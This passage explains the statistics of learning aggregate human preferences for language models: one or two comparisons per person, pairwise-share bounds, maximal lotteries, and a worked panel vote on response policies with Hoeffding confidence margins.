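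One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights. The developer asks each person about a random direction q, and records q if she picks the response that lies in that direction and zero if she picks the other. The directions someone accepts are all on the same side as her own weights, so they point towards those weights on average. With T people, the estimate is

(1 / (c · T)) · Σ (recorded directions),

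where c is a known constant that depends only on the number of features, d. The average weights determine which response has the highest average utility.

But one comparison per person can't show how much people disagree. Suppose half of one population wants only more detail and the other half only less, while another population is divided in the same way over caution. Every question splits both populations evenly, however the two responses differ in detail and caution. Yet a very detailed response would please half of the first population and annoy the other half, while the second population wouldn't care. A developer who wants to avoid dividing people can't tell from the answers which population they are dealing with.

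A second question to the same person can tell them apart. First ask her to choose between two responses, one of which has more detail and more caution. Then use a pair where one response has more detail but less caution. In the population divided over detail, each person either picks the more detailed response both times or rejects it both times. In the population divided over caution, each person picks it exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. The number of people needed grows as follows, leaving out constant factors:

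| Answers per person | What the developer learns | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average weights | (d / ε²) · log(1/δ) |
| 2 | Average weights and how much people vary | (d / ε²) · log(d/δ) |
| k | Moments up to the k-th | (2π)ᵏ · k · d^⌈k/2⌉ / ε² · log(d/δ) |
| 2 | The k-th moment, for any k | k · (d + 1)^(3k+2) / ε² · log(d/δ) |

Here ε is the error allowed and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The k-th moment is the set of averages of products of k weights. The first moment gives the average weights, and the second shows how they vary. Halving the error takes four times as many people. Learning finer details from two answers per person is possible in principle but may be impractical. With ten features and k = 3, the factor that doesn't depend on ε or δ is about 74,000 with three answers per person and about 860 billion with two. These are upper limits, so a better method might need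 far fewer people.

The developer has to store each person's two answers together, but can label them with a random code instead of a name. One question about strength of preference, such as whether the person strongly prefers the first response, also identifies the distribution for almost any definition of "strongly". Ge and colleagues do not determine how many people would have to answer it.

These results seem to conflict with the survey by Halpern and colleagues, who explain that comparisons generally can't identify the response with the highest average utility, even when there are only two responses, because they don't fully show how strongly people feel. The few-query results avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's weights have the same overall size and that the developer can ask about every direction. The first assumption puts everyone's utility on a common scale, which people's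 choices don't provide, as with Jonas and Kim.

### What pairwise totals show

Suppose the list of responses is short, and the developer has asked enough people about each pair to know what share of the population prefers each response in it. These shares can come from one anonymous answer per person. As an earlier example showed, they are enough to apply the Borda rule but don't generally show how many people like each response best. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shares to set an upper limit on how many people can like each response best. If 80% of people prefer A to B, at most 20% can have B as their favourite. The limit for each response is its smallest share against any rival.

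Sometimes these limits are enough to identify a necessary winner. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 85% prefer A to C and 90% prefer A to D. At most 20% can have B as their favourite, 15% C and 10% D, so at least 55% must favour A, and A is certain to win under plurality. With many responses, the limits usually add up to too much to guarantee that any one response wins.

Kim and colleagues use the limits to train a model to give responses in proportion to their support. The probability of each response is its limit divided by the sum of all the limits. In the earlier example where every pair split the population evenly, all three limits are 50%, so each response gets a probability of one third. This is at least two thirds of the share of people whose favourite it is, whatever the true shares are.

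The method can't always choose the Condorcet winner, because that would give no probability to the minority's favourites. A setting lets the developer trade proportionality against choosing the Condorcet winner. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method's choices beat a random film 60% of the time at the most proportional setting, and every film got at least 49% of its proportional share on average. At the other extreme, its choices won 78% of the time, the same as standard reward learning, but some films got no probability. Tests on a small language model with simulated annotators gave less clear results, and standard training was more proportional on one of the three topics.

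A maximal lottery also uses only the pairwise totals. It assigns the options probabilities such that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. The earlier group of 23 voters had a cycle, with A beating B by 1 vote, B beating C by 3, and C beating A by 7. The maximal lottery for that group picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against A, for example, it wins by 7 votes when it picks C and loses by 1 when it picks B, which is seven times as likely, so it breaks even on average.

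According to the survey, maximal lotteries have the best possible worst-case guarantee on average reward when each person gives one anonymous Bradley–Terry comparison and everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let η measure how closely answers follow rewards. When η is large, the best response can have an average reward up to about η/2 times the lottery's. For standard reward learning without a penalty for changing the model, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. The lottery can still leave a minority with very little reward, because if 51% of people prefer one of two responses, it always chooses that one.

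### Putting a short menu to a panel

The survey doesn't discuss possible or necessary winners, and there appears to be no published case of developers using them to decide when they have enough preference data for a language model. The test would be better suited to a smaller decision than to ranking individual responses. For example, a developer could ask people to choose between a few written policies for the model's behaviour, then train the model to follow the winner.

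Suppose the policies for sensitive requests are to answer in full (A), answer in general terms (B), refuse (C), or first ask why the user wants to know (D). The developer draws 1,000 people at random from the public and asks each of them several questions. Halfway through, the record for B looks like this:

| Rival | Prefer B | Don't prefer B | Not yet known | Lower limit for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
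| A | 572 | 331 | 97 | 52.0% |
| C | 655 | 240 | 105 | 60.3% |
| D | 521 | 402 | 77 | 46.9% |

More than 500 of the 1,000 people prefer B to each rival, so B is certain to be the panel's Condorcet winner. But another panel of 1,000 people might have given different answers, so the result for the public can only be probable. A standard margin for chance differences, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

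t = √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the size of the panel, δ is the accepted chance of error and K is the number of shares checked. Four policies give 12 shares, because each can be compared with three others. All 12 count, since the developer didn't know in advance that B would lead. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 5.2 percentage points. Subtracting it from each share of the panel known to prefer B gives the last column. The panel shows with 95% confidence that most of the public prefers B to A and to C, but not yet that most prefer B to D.

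The developer could ask the remaining 77 people to compare B with D. If at least 32 of them prefer B, the lower limit rises above 50%. Otherwise, if support for B over D stayed at 52.1%, the panel would need more than 6,200 people. The developer can ask the same panel more questions without weakening the 95% guarantee, because the margin already allows for whatever the panel's full preferences turn out to be. But recruiting more people until B passes weakens the guarantee, because each new check is another chance to pass by luck, so the developer should fix the size of the panel in advance or use a margin designed for repeated checks.

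The developer would also apply the stopping test under the Borda rule by calculating B's average worst-case lead over each rival across the panel. With four policies and 1,000 people, the developer can be 95% confident that B is the public's winner if this lead is more than 0.31 places against every rival. The Condorcet result still holds if some people's preferences have real gaps.

With only four policies, even one question per person could work. The policies form six pairs, so asking 1,000 people about each pair would take 6,000 people and give the same 5.2-point margin on every pair. But 100 responses to a single prompt form 4,950 pairs, so the same approach would take nearly five million people.

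The margin covers only random sampling error. If people with strong views are more likely to accept the invitation, the panel's views could differ from the public's by much more than 5 points, and paid annotators are not a random sample of the public. Adding a fifth policy would also mean asking the panel again.

The vote also does not show that training will produce the behaviour people chose. Panel members may have understood "in general terms" differently, and the model may apply it badly to requests that nobody considered. The developer could ask some panel members to judge whether the trained model's responses follow the policy. If they judged 1,000 responses drawn at random from real use, then with 95% confidence the share they found to follow the policy would be at most 3.9 percentage points higher than the share they would find if they judged all responses from real use.
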